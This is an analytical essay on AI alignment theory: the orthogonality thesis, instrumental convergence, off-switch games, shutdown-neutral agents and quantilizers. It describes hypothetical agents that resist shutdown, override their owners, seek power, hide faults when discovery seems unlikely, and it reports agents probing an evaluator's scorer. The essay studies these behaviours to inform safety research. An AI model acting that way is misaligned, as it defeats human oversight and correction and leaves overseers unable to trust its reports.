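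Armstrong's Oracle argument adds the most to Bostrom's, because it describes a way to build a system that combines high intelligence with an arbitrary goal, instead of deriving that combination from a definition. Even if the Oracle knew that making paper clips was pointless, this would affect the system questioning it only if that system asked about it and cared about the answer. But the argument assumes that accurate prediction doesn't depend on having particular goals, and that the questioning system's goal won't change as it learns. Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely, not that they prove it for machines people could build.

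He also considers the opposite view, that all superintelligent systems would end up with the same few goals. This would have to happen despite everything that designers who wanted other goals did to prevent it. He adds that if goals do drift from what designers intend, they might diverge as easily as converge.

If Bostrom and Armstrong are right, making an AI rational will improve its beliefs and plans but will not determine its goals. Anyone who recommends making AI rational first would then need to give separate advice about its goals.

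### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis but deny that it supports the usual argument for AI risk. They set out that argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction.

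They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, by which they mean intelligence like a human's but greater, including the ability to reflect on goals. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the meaning does change, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon use a chess program to show why they think instrumental intelligence is not enough to make a system dangerous. The program may play better than any human, but it represents nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that more electricity would help it play better. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, the range of things that a system treats as relevant. People do this often. An adult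 playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon argue that a system that could widen its frame enough to consider power stations should also be able to consider whether winning matters.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The argument for AI risk requires the program to have thoughts such as "killing all humans would improve my chances of winning", but apparently never to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this limit on its thinking arbitrary.

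Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so a system could not discover a better goal by reflecting. They reply that people who warn of AI risk would have to state and defend this claim, and have not done so. The other is to say that a system might see that its goal is wrong and still not be motivated to change it. Müller and Cannon doubt that such insight without motivation is possible, and ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation would be dangerous. But a system that isn't motivated by morality might still be strongly motivated to win at Go.

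### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied to the objection point by point in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways an intelligent system might fail to act on better goals.

| Suggestion | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It is unable to reflect on its goals | False, because a superintelligence can do whatever people can |
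| It is able to reflect but doesn't | It would sometimes reflect, but how often is an open question and may depend on its design |
| It reflects but never revises its goals | Nearly true, with exceptions in special situations |
| It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones | False, because an AI system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

The third answer is the most important. Suppose a system that wants to maximize paper clips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It still has its original goal, so it judges each option by how many paper clips would result. Switching to ecosystems would almost certainly mean fewer clips, so it doesn't switch. A system can therefore reflect on its goal and still keep it. Bostrom calls this tendency to protect one's final goals "goal-content integrity".

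The exceptions follow the same logic. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the paper clip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paper clip in reach. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips. The paper clip maker obeys because that leads to more paper clips. Bostrom gives other cases, such as an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trade with it.

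Häggström also disputes the idea that there are thoughts the Go program cannot have. It could consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them. If "better" means winning more games, the claim that keeping them is better is false, other things being equal, and a more intelligent system is more likely to reject false claims. If "better" means breaking fewer of the Ten Commandments, the program could agree that the claim is true and not care.

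### What survives of the objection

Häggström's reply succeeds against the charge that "intelligence" has to change its meaning. Müller and Cannon's own example supports him: they contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who looks beyond the immediate battle and may give it up to win the war. But the general has changed only her means, and she could be brilliant at this without ever asking whether the war is worth winning. A broad enough instrumental intelligence can therefore think about power stations and bribes while its final goal stays the same.

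The reply is less successful at showing that real systems will have stable final goals. When someone asked Häggström why the paper clip maker couldn't rise above its narrow outlook, he answered that a system that did so never had paper clips as its final goal. That is true by definition. It describes how an agent with one fixed goal would behave, but doesn't show whether training will produce such agents. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular.

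People often change a goal because it conflicts with something else they value. A lawyer who wants to become a partner may give up that ambition when she sees how little time it would leave for her children. Some language models may be more like her than like the paper clip maker, since Chawla and colleagues found that a single model can use several incompatible rankings. Reflection could change which ranking such a system acts on. Müller and Cannon may therefore be right that some generally intelligent systems would revise their goals. But the new goals would depend on what the system already valued, and the objection doesn't show that they would be more ethical.

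Someone who wants AI to be rational first should therefore worry about which goals a system has when it begins to reflect. If developers perfected its reasoning before working on its goals, the system might judge later corrections by the goals it already had and resist them.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Häggström's paper clip maker judges its goal only by that goal. Some philosophers think reason supplies an independent standard, so an agent can be irrational in what it wants. Derek Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. On Monday he would rather have agony on Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows the pain will be real and will be his, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would.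 Parfit concluded that the preference itself is irrational.

Bostrom takes no position on this. He needs only the weaker claim that the man could be intelligent, since the man may be excellent at prediction and planning. Someone who follows Hume can explain part of what is wrong with the man without judging his ends. Suppose the man has an operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he pays $10 to move it to Tuesday, although it will hurt far more then. On Tuesday morning he pays $100 to move it back. He has lost $110 and still has the operation on Wednesday. His preferences conflict over time, so he fails by his own standards.

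But removing the conflict would not necessarily make him care about future Tuesdays. If he could rewrite his own mind on Monday, he would have no reason to add that concern, and would instead remove the concern he is going to feel on Tuesday, because it will spoil his plan. He would then be consistent, but he would lie in agony every Tuesday without doing anything about it. Parfit would presumably still call him irrational. A Humean would call him very strange, and add that people find his preference irrational because they can't imagine sharing it.

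The example matters for AI because the two sides would recommend different training. On the Humean view, training a system to have consistent preferences improves its rationality about ends. On Parfit's view, the same training could turn an occasional irrational preference into a permanent one. Developers who agree with Parfit would also have to train a system to recognize which ends are worth pursuing. They would need examples of rational and irrational ends, and people disagree about many of those.

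### Korsgaard on means and ends

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes a different objection to the Humean view. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she argues that a principle about means can't be the only principle of practical reason. In one of her examples, Howard needs a course of injections now to live past fifty, but he refuses because he has a horror of injections. He may be irrational, because he wants a long life and rejects the only means to it. Or he may prefer a shorter life without injections, in which case he has made no mistake.

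To call Howard irrational, we have to distinguish his end from what he is most strongly moved to do. Korsgaard thinks a Humean can't do this. If a person's end is whatever she most wants at the time, then whatever she does serves her end, and she can never violate the principle that one should take the means to one's ends. Korsgaard concludes that having an end involves committing oneself to it and treating it as a reason to act. On her view, instrumental rationality therefore depends on something that gives ends this authority.

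A Humean can answer that Howard's settled preferences provide the distinction. If he ranks long life above comfort whenever he is calm, and changes his mind only when he sees a needle, his fear has made him act against what he generally wants. Korsgaard could ask why his calm preferences should have authority over his frightened ones. The Humean may have no answer, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on one. To predict what a machine will do, an engineer has to know what it pursues and how effectively, but doesn't have to know whether it ought to pursue it.

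Korsgaard's argument also does little to determine which ends an agent must have. A gangster can commit himself to revenge, treat it as a reason and take the necessary means. Ruling him out requires a further argument that anyone who has ends must respect other people. Kantians have offered such arguments, but these are much more controversial than the claim about means.

If Korsgaard is right, a program that steers reliably towards a target isn't instrumentally rational, because it has not committed itself to that target. Making an AI rational first would require building something that can adopt an end and ask whether that end is worth adopting. This is close to Vervaeke's demand that a rational machine care, which nobody has shown how to meet.

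### Moral truths that motivate

Moral rationalists challenge the thesis more directly. They think reason alone can discover moral truths and move people to act on them. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths are self-motivating, a large part of Bostrom's graph represents agents that can't exist. For example, if everyone who fully understood that cruelty is wrong were moved to avoid it, no agent could fully understand this and still be contentedly cruel.

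Bostrom replies that an agent could be excellent at means-ends reasoning yet lack whatever faculty it takes to understand moral truths fully. This saves the thesis, but it fits badly with a superintelligence that exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. Häggström argues that because such a system would have every human ability, it could reflect on its goals, so a defender of the thesis can't easily use both replies.

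Häggström argues instead that moral truth could correct a superintelligence only if three claims hold. There must be an objective moral truth, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and any such agent that knows it must act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If each claim were 60 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be only about 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Häggström is sceptical of the combination but concedes that, if it were true, most of his case for stable goals would fail.

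People might not be safe even if a superintelligence followed the true morality. If that morality required as much pleasure as possible, the superintelligence might turn all available matter into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently, which is unlikely to be human brains. Müller and Cannon also acknowledge some moral arguments for human extinction, though they don't endorse the conclusion.

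### Whether instrumental rationality would come alone

Some moral realists have recently shifted the argument from what is possible to what is likely. They grant that one can imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips, but they compare it to a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, which is also imaginable but not something we should expect of most brilliant biologists. They argue that instrumental rationality is only part of general rationality. A system able to take over the world would have to reason well about mathematics, physics and much else, so it would be odd if it could not also reason well about morality. They compare this to human evolution, which shaped people to reproduce but also gave them a general ability to reason, which they have used to criticize some of their instincts.

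A Humean can reply that a system has a reason to correct some errors and not others. If it makes mistakes in calculus, its factories will collapse, so it has a reason to learn calculus whatever its goal. But a mistake about whether suffering matters won't hinder a system whose goal is to make paper clips. To bargain with people or deceive them, it does need to know what they believe about suffering, but it can know this without knowing whether suffering matters, just as a fraudster can predict what his victims will think is fair without knowing what is fair.

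The comparison with mathematics also assumes that good reasoning leads everyone to the same morality. Reasoning can expose contradictions, but a person who values only pleasure and a person who also values just punishment can each remove every contradiction from their views and still disagree. A realist will say that reason also lets people see that some things are worth pursuing, which may be true but is the point in dispute.

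A weaker version of the argument doesn't need moral realism. People who learn to imagine vividly what it is like to be a slave are less likely to support slavery. They learn an ordinary fact about someone's experience, and it changes their values because they already have some sympathy. A system trained on human writing might respond to such facts similarly. Greater intelligence would then tend to come with better goals in such systems, even if the orthogonality thesis were true of possible minds in general. Whether a training method produces this response is an empirical question, and we can't answer it for machines by citing clever people with good or bad values.

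If the realists are right, the dangerous period is when a system is already good at achieving its ends but doesn't yet understand which ends are worthwhile. Making AI rational first would then mean developing its moral understanding early. But if the Humeans are right, developers couldn't rely on that understanding to correct a system's goals.

### Whether goals and intelligence can be separated

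In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) doubts that intelligence and goals are separate things, an assumption Bostrom and his critics usually share when they argue about how the two are related. She draws on research into embodied cognition, which holds that thinking depends on the body, perception and emotion. She writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a "pure rationality" separable from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's thinking and objectives. Human intelligence seems to her to be a tightly connected system that includes desires, a sense of self and common sense.

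She applies this to an example from Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system has to restore carbon dioxide to its earlier level and decides to do so by eliminating the human population. Mitchell objects that such a system would be superintelligent yet lack basic common sense. But the system might know that nobody wanted this result. If it went ahead anyway, it would lack concern for people, which common sense doesn't obviously provide.

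Mitchell's evidence also comes from human beings, whose emotions and reasoning evolved together. It shows that the two are connected in people, but it doesn't show that they must be connected in every intelligent machine. Programs can play chess and Go without emotions, though Mitchell could fairly answer that these are narrow skills. Language models are a harder case for her because they have broad abilities and no bodies. However, they acquired those abilities from the writing of people who do have bodies, and may have picked up human biases and values in the process. To that extent, they support her view that intelligence and goals develop together.

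Even if thinking and feeling were completely connected, intelligent agents could still have very different goals. Armstrong points out that brilliant scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and that the mathematician Ted Kaczynski became a murderer. All of them had human brains, with reasoning and emotion as closely connected as Mitchell describes. If she is right, developers might be unable to combine every goal with every level of intelligence, but many of the possible combinations could still be dangerous.

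Her view creates a different problem for someone who wants AI to be rational first. If reasoning depends on emotions and desires, a developer could not perfect a system's reasoning first and set its goals later, because every change to one would risk changing the other. A laboratory could test this by training copies of one model towards very different goals and comparing how well they reason about unrelated subjects. If they reasoned equally well, their intelligence would be separable from those goals. If their reasoning got worse as their goals became less human, Mitchell's doubt would apply to machines as well as people.

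## Whether a more rational AI would be safer

Good reasoning may not give an AI system good goals, but it could still make the system safer. Many accidents come from false beliefs. A pharmacy system that misreads a prescription can poison a patient even though its builders wanted her to get well. If the system reasoned better, it would misread fewer prescriptions. If its confidence also matched its accuracy, it would ask a pharmacist about the doubtful ones.

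A rational agent is also easier to predict for anyone who knows its goal. A passenger may not know which streets a good taxi driver will take, but she can be fairly sure of reaching the airport. She can't be sure of that with an erratic driver. Consistency helps testers too, because a system that always makes the same mistake will probably make it during a test, while a system that errs at random may pass the test and fail later.

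Another argument, which researchers have worked out in more detail, is that a rational system that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it.

### The off-switch game

A conventional agent that maximizes expected utility has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design without this incentive. Their robot's only goal is to do what is best for a particular human, but it doesn't know exactly what she wants. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

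Suppose a household robot is considering repainting its owner's kitchen. It estimates a 0.6 probability that she would like the result, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 probability that she would hate it, which would be worth −20.

| Option | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Paint without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask an owner who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

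Asking is best because the owner will stop the robot exactly when painting would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses what is best for her, the robot never does worse by deferring, and it does strictly better if it is unsure whether the act would be good or bad. The robot doesn't need a special rule about the switch, since its own goal is served when the owner uses the switch whenever she has good reason to.

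This works only if her decision depends on what she wants. If she tossed a coin, deferring would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. People are more reliable than coins, but they do make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whichever answer is right, then deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

The robot will still ask if she errs less than about 43 percent of the time. That threshold falls sharply as the robot becomes more confident that she would like the new kitchen.

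| Probability that she would like it | Value of painting at once | Value of asking | Robot asks only if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01*e* | 0.002 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine shouldn't always defer to people. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't show the child an off switch. But they warn that a machine will be hard to correct if it overestimates how well it knows people's preferences, and ineffective if it underestimates this, like a painter who asks about every brushstroke. They also found that making a robot willing to wait for approval reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

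### When a rational robot stops asking

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of human error can be enough to stop an AI from deferring to a person. In its example, a digital assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90 percent sure that she would want it. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40, while asking Alice first would have an expected utility of 40.5 if she never gave a misleading answer. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 percent, Rob books without asking. Alice's error rate might easily be higher than that, since people misspeak, lie and deceive themselves about what they want.

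Rob would still be willing to hear her answer if Rob could ignore the answer. At an error rate of 2 percent, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth concludes that wanting information is different from deferring, because an agent that defers gives up the option of overruling the person it asked.

Neth accepts that if Rob's probabilities are reasonable, Rob may be right not to defer. If it really is 90 percent likely that Alice wants the hotel, her refusal may well be a mistake. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people whose preferences designers can't specify correctly, and that protection now depends on designers giving the machine the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard.

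The proof also assumes that the robot is certain it will revise its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact revision takes too much computation in complicated cases, so a real system can only approximate it. Neth argues that it is sometimes rational for an agent to refuse free information if it gives any probability to revising its beliefs wrongly. The same can be true of agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The proof therefore guarantees deference only for an ideal agent that no working system matches. A system close to that ideal may defer most of the time, but it is not certain to.

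Even a perfectly rational human may not be able to count on an AI to defer to her if it has information she lacks. For example, a navigation system might learn that a bridge is closed but only be able to ask its driver to approve a new route, without explaining why. She would sensibly refuse because the usual road is shorter, so the system serves her better by changing the route without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a helpful AI's best strategy in such cases sometimes involves avoiding shutdown, and that letting the human and the AI communicate a little can make the AI defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this type respects shutdown under four conditions, including that it knows what the human has observed. As AI systems learn more that people don't know, such cases will probably become more common.

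### Errors in the robot's model

Carey (2017) makes a different objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. Carey points out that uncertainty makes a machine correctable only if the machine is uncertain about the right things.

Suppose a programming error, a missing minus sign, makes the painting robot count the bad outcome as +20 instead of −20. It now values painting at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. It is still uncertain whether its owner would like the new colour, but it rates painting as worthwhile either way. When she tells it to stop, it correctly infers that she dislikes the colour but carries on painting. Better reasoning wouldn't help, because the robot has reasoned correctly from a faulty description of what is good for her.

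In Carey's example, a machine has a 10 percent chance of containing such an error, and in half of those cases it ignores its instructions and causes a loss of 50. This is a 5 percent chance of losing 50, or an average loss of 2.5. The machine can never gain its owner more than 2, so she is better off without it. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the faulty machine can decide whether to obey it.

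If designers force the machine to obey a shutdown instruction, its supervisor can tell it to do something safe that is worth 1 and shut it down if it does something else. The expected value is then 0.9. But a faulty machine might avoid any situation in which the instruction works. Rewarding the machine for shutting down may also make it shut down when nothing is wrong. Designers could instead give it as much reward for shutting down as for continuing. Carey shows that this works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly increases it, for example because the machine can reuse the button's parts.

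He recommends a separate shutdown module that is small enough for engineers to verify and works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove it. This seems wise, because people most need an off switch when the machine's reasoning about what they want has gone wrong.

### Pursuing a bad goal well

The simplest argument against making AI more rational is that rationality helps with bad goals as much as good ones. A burglar who plans carefully steals more than one who doesn't. If an advanced AI's goals are also independent of its intelligence, developers who improve its reasoning before getting its goals right could make it more dangerous.

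Bostrom adds that the goal need not be malicious. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means. The means he lists are survival, keeping one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

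The robot doesn't need a survival instinct for this. *Instrumental convergence* compares the mistake of assuming it has one to concluding that airline passengers must enjoy buying tickets because they all bought one. In August 2026, METR's investigators reported on an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. They saw it as a real case of instrumental convergence because the agents seemed to want to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked and also to gain knowledge, capabilities and freedom of action that might be useful later.

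### How much rationality predicts

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks how much of Bostrom's claim follows from instrumental rationality alone. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him reach his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. An AI could likewise benefit from more computers and still have better things to do than acquire them.

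Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia that always maximizes expected utility and whose desires come at random from all possible desires. If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. When she has more options or makes a series of choices, he finds three biases.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result may suit her desires extremely well or extremely badly, while the possible results of a gamble tend to average out. The certain act is therefore more often the best one. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's chances of choosing three acts that differ in how much they leave to chance are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

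She is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes A and B, or change them so that she will choose A. She keeps her desires in two of these three possible futures, so if each future is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep them two times out of three.

The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent can see ten different prizes, one on offer each day, and the game ends when she takes one. She will decline the first prize nine times out of ten, because it is her favourite only one time in ten.

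The claim that Sia has these biases is weaker than the claim that she will protect herself and gather resources. Gallow describes a game in which she can take a safe option and stop, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Her bias towards later choices makes her more likely to play, despite a one-in-six risk of death. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow added that one bias favours plans for gaining power and another counts against them. Power leads to further choices, so there are more of these plans, but their results are less certain. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

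The calculation has limited bearing on real systems because developers don't choose desires at random. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of Bostrom's argument but doubts the assumption himself. A system trained to complete long, expensive projects may have much more use for money and survival than Sia does.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) instead considers goals that fit an agent's training, and how the agent would act in a new situation where it can shut down or move among states it never met before. If such a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the value of shutdown with that of one of *n* new states the agent could keep returning to gives a goal that fits the training equally well but favours staying on. Under the paper's assumptions, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, or at least 90 percent if *n*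 is 9.

This result is closer to practice, but it still counts goals as if training were equally likely to produce each one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on the grounds that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values is little evidence of how it will behave with the values it has. If training usually produced one of the unusual goals that permit shutdown, it wouldn't matter how many goals don't.

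Gallow's analysis also weakens the case that a rational AI would be predictable. The passenger can predict what the taxi driver will do because she knows where he is going. If she didn't, she could infer from his skill only that he would probably reach his destination, wherever that was.

### Designs that don't maximize

Some researchers have deliberately designed agents that depart from ideal rationality. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016. It starts from the actions that a trusted source, such as a careful person, might take, with the probability of each. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to those probabilities. Since no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was for the trusted source,

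expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the trusted source ÷ *q*

Suppose a hospital manager is equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans for shortening waiting times, and the plan with the highest score falsifies the records. A maximizer always chooses that plan. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it falsifies the records one time in 100. The manager would do so one time in 1,000.

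The quantilizer is much safer than the maximizer for a single decision, but the risk accumulates. Over 100 independent decisions of this kind, the chance that it falsifies the records at least once is about 63 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the manager. The quantilizer also can't choose a plan the manager would never have thought of, so it may not help much with problems that nobody knows how to solve.

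*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another approach, in which agents act as if they were certain that nobody would switch them off or change their software. Such an agent has no reason to guard its off switch, but this departure from epistemic rationality can cause accidents. For example, the agent might open a gas valve, assuming it will still be running to close it.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

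Elliott Thornley proposes changing the agent's preferences and leaving its beliefs alone. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he looks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when they have to give something up to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that an agent will prevent shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on, and will cause it if it expects to do more good by being off.

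Thornley therefore wants agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent would rather deliver more parcels than fewer, whether it will run for one day or ten. But it has no preference between a one-day and a ten-day future, however many parcels it delivers in each. This is a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

Suppose the agent will run for either one day or ten, depending on whether someone presses the button. It can interfere with the button, but doing so takes as long as delivering one parcel.

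| Choice | Parcels in one day | Parcels in ten days | Chance of early shutdown | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 |
| Interfere with it | 9 | 99 | 10% | 90 |

An agent that maximizes expected parcels will interfere with the button. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length. Since 10 is more than 9 and 100 is more than 99, it leaves the button alone. It knows that interfering would make early shutdown less likely, but it gives this no weight in its decision. It can therefore plan sensibly for shutdown, unlike an agent that acts as if shutdown were impossible.

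To train such agents, Thornley and his colleagues reduce the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The agent gets the most reward by choosing lengths at random and doing as well as possible in each run. They first tested this in gridworlds, small simulated mazes made of squares. Researchers score the agents on usefulness, which measures how well they pursue the goal given the length of the run, and neutrality, which measures how evenly they choose between lengths. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks in gridworlds to score close to the maximum on both.

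These results show that the two properties are compatible in simple settings. A gridworld agent chooses among a few moves and has no representation of people who might want to switch it off. A language model that works for weeks could learn to be neutral about the length of its training tasks and still object to losing an important project halfway through.

### Whether the departures would last

Thornley's agents can have gaps in their preferences without losing anything, so the usual money-pump argument gives them little reason to fill the gaps. They might have a different reason to do so if they can plan over many runs. Suppose half of an agent's days are quiet and half are busy. A short run delivers 10 parcels on a quiet day and 50 on a busy day, while a long run always delivers 100.

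If the agent picks the length of each run at random, half its runs are short and deliver 30 parcels on average. It could instead choose long runs on quiet days and short runs on busy ones. Half its runs would still be short, but they would deliver 50 parcels each, and the long ones would deliver as many as before. This plan is better by the agent's own preferences. But an agent that follows it is no longer neutral on any particular day, and on quiet days it acts as if it wanted to stay on. Designers would have to check for such plans in training, but the problem wouldn't show up there if the system planned only for its current run.

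A quantilizer is more likely to lose its protection because its developers lower *q*. Doing so can improve results, and competition gives them a reason to do it. At *q* = 0.001, the hospital's quantilizer always picks the top plan and falsifies the records, just as a maximizer does.

The robot's deference in the off-switch game could fade without anyone changing its design. As the painting robot learns more about its owner, it might become 99.9 percent sure of her tastes, and it would then ignore her if she erred more than one time in 500. This will seldom do harm if the robot's confidence is justified, but if it is overconfident, its owner loses the ability to correct it when she needs to. Better calibration therefore matters more as a system becomes less willing to defer.

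Developers can't count on rationality to keep a trained preference in place if further training or experience gradually erodes it. Goal preservation is on Bostrom's list, and Gallow found some support for it, which gives some reason to hope that a rational system would preserve whatever safe preferences its developers gave it. But *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. This argument is convincing for goals that simply lapse. It is less convincing if the agent has to act to change its goal, for example by rewriting its own code, because, like Häggström's paper clip maker, it would judge that step by its old goal.

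### Better beliefs and better choices

Epistemic and instrumental rationality can affect risk differently. Scientist AI, the proposed predictor without goals, would have no reason of its own to resist shutdown. But accurate beliefs make a system with goals more effective at pursuing them. Benthall (2015) observes in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that hacking and manipulating people both depend partly on prediction.

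Benthall finds this reassuring because he thinks a system can't improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself. Its calculations can't become more than perfectly accurate, its hardware limits its speed, and it has no intelligent way to choose better starting beliefs without evidence. To improve further, it needs better data or faster computers, which it has to get from outside. These limits are real, but a system may be a long way from reaching them. An agent with internet access can also collect data for itself. His point is still useful to developers, who can limit what a system learns about by restricting its data.

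More accurate beliefs can make the same system safer or more dangerous, depending on how well people supervise it. For example, a system might gain 10 if it hides a fault in its work successfully and lose 30 if inspectors find out. It will hide the fault if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 25 percent.

| True chance of discovery | Chance the system believes | What it does | What it would do with accurate beliefs |
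|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | Hides the fault | Reports it |
| 10% | 40% | Reports the fault | Hides it |

Correcting a system's beliefs about its chance of being caught makes it honest if inspections are good, but removes its only reason to be honest if they are poor. Improving its instrumental rationality has a similar effect, because a system that chooses its means badly might hide faults even when it expects to get caught, while one that chooses well responds to the real incentives. But a system that is very good at choosing means may also look for ways to make discovery less likely, so the inspectors have to improve along with it. In such cases, before developers make a system's beliefs more accurate, they should make sure that an accurate estimate of the chance of discovery would discourage it from hiding anything.
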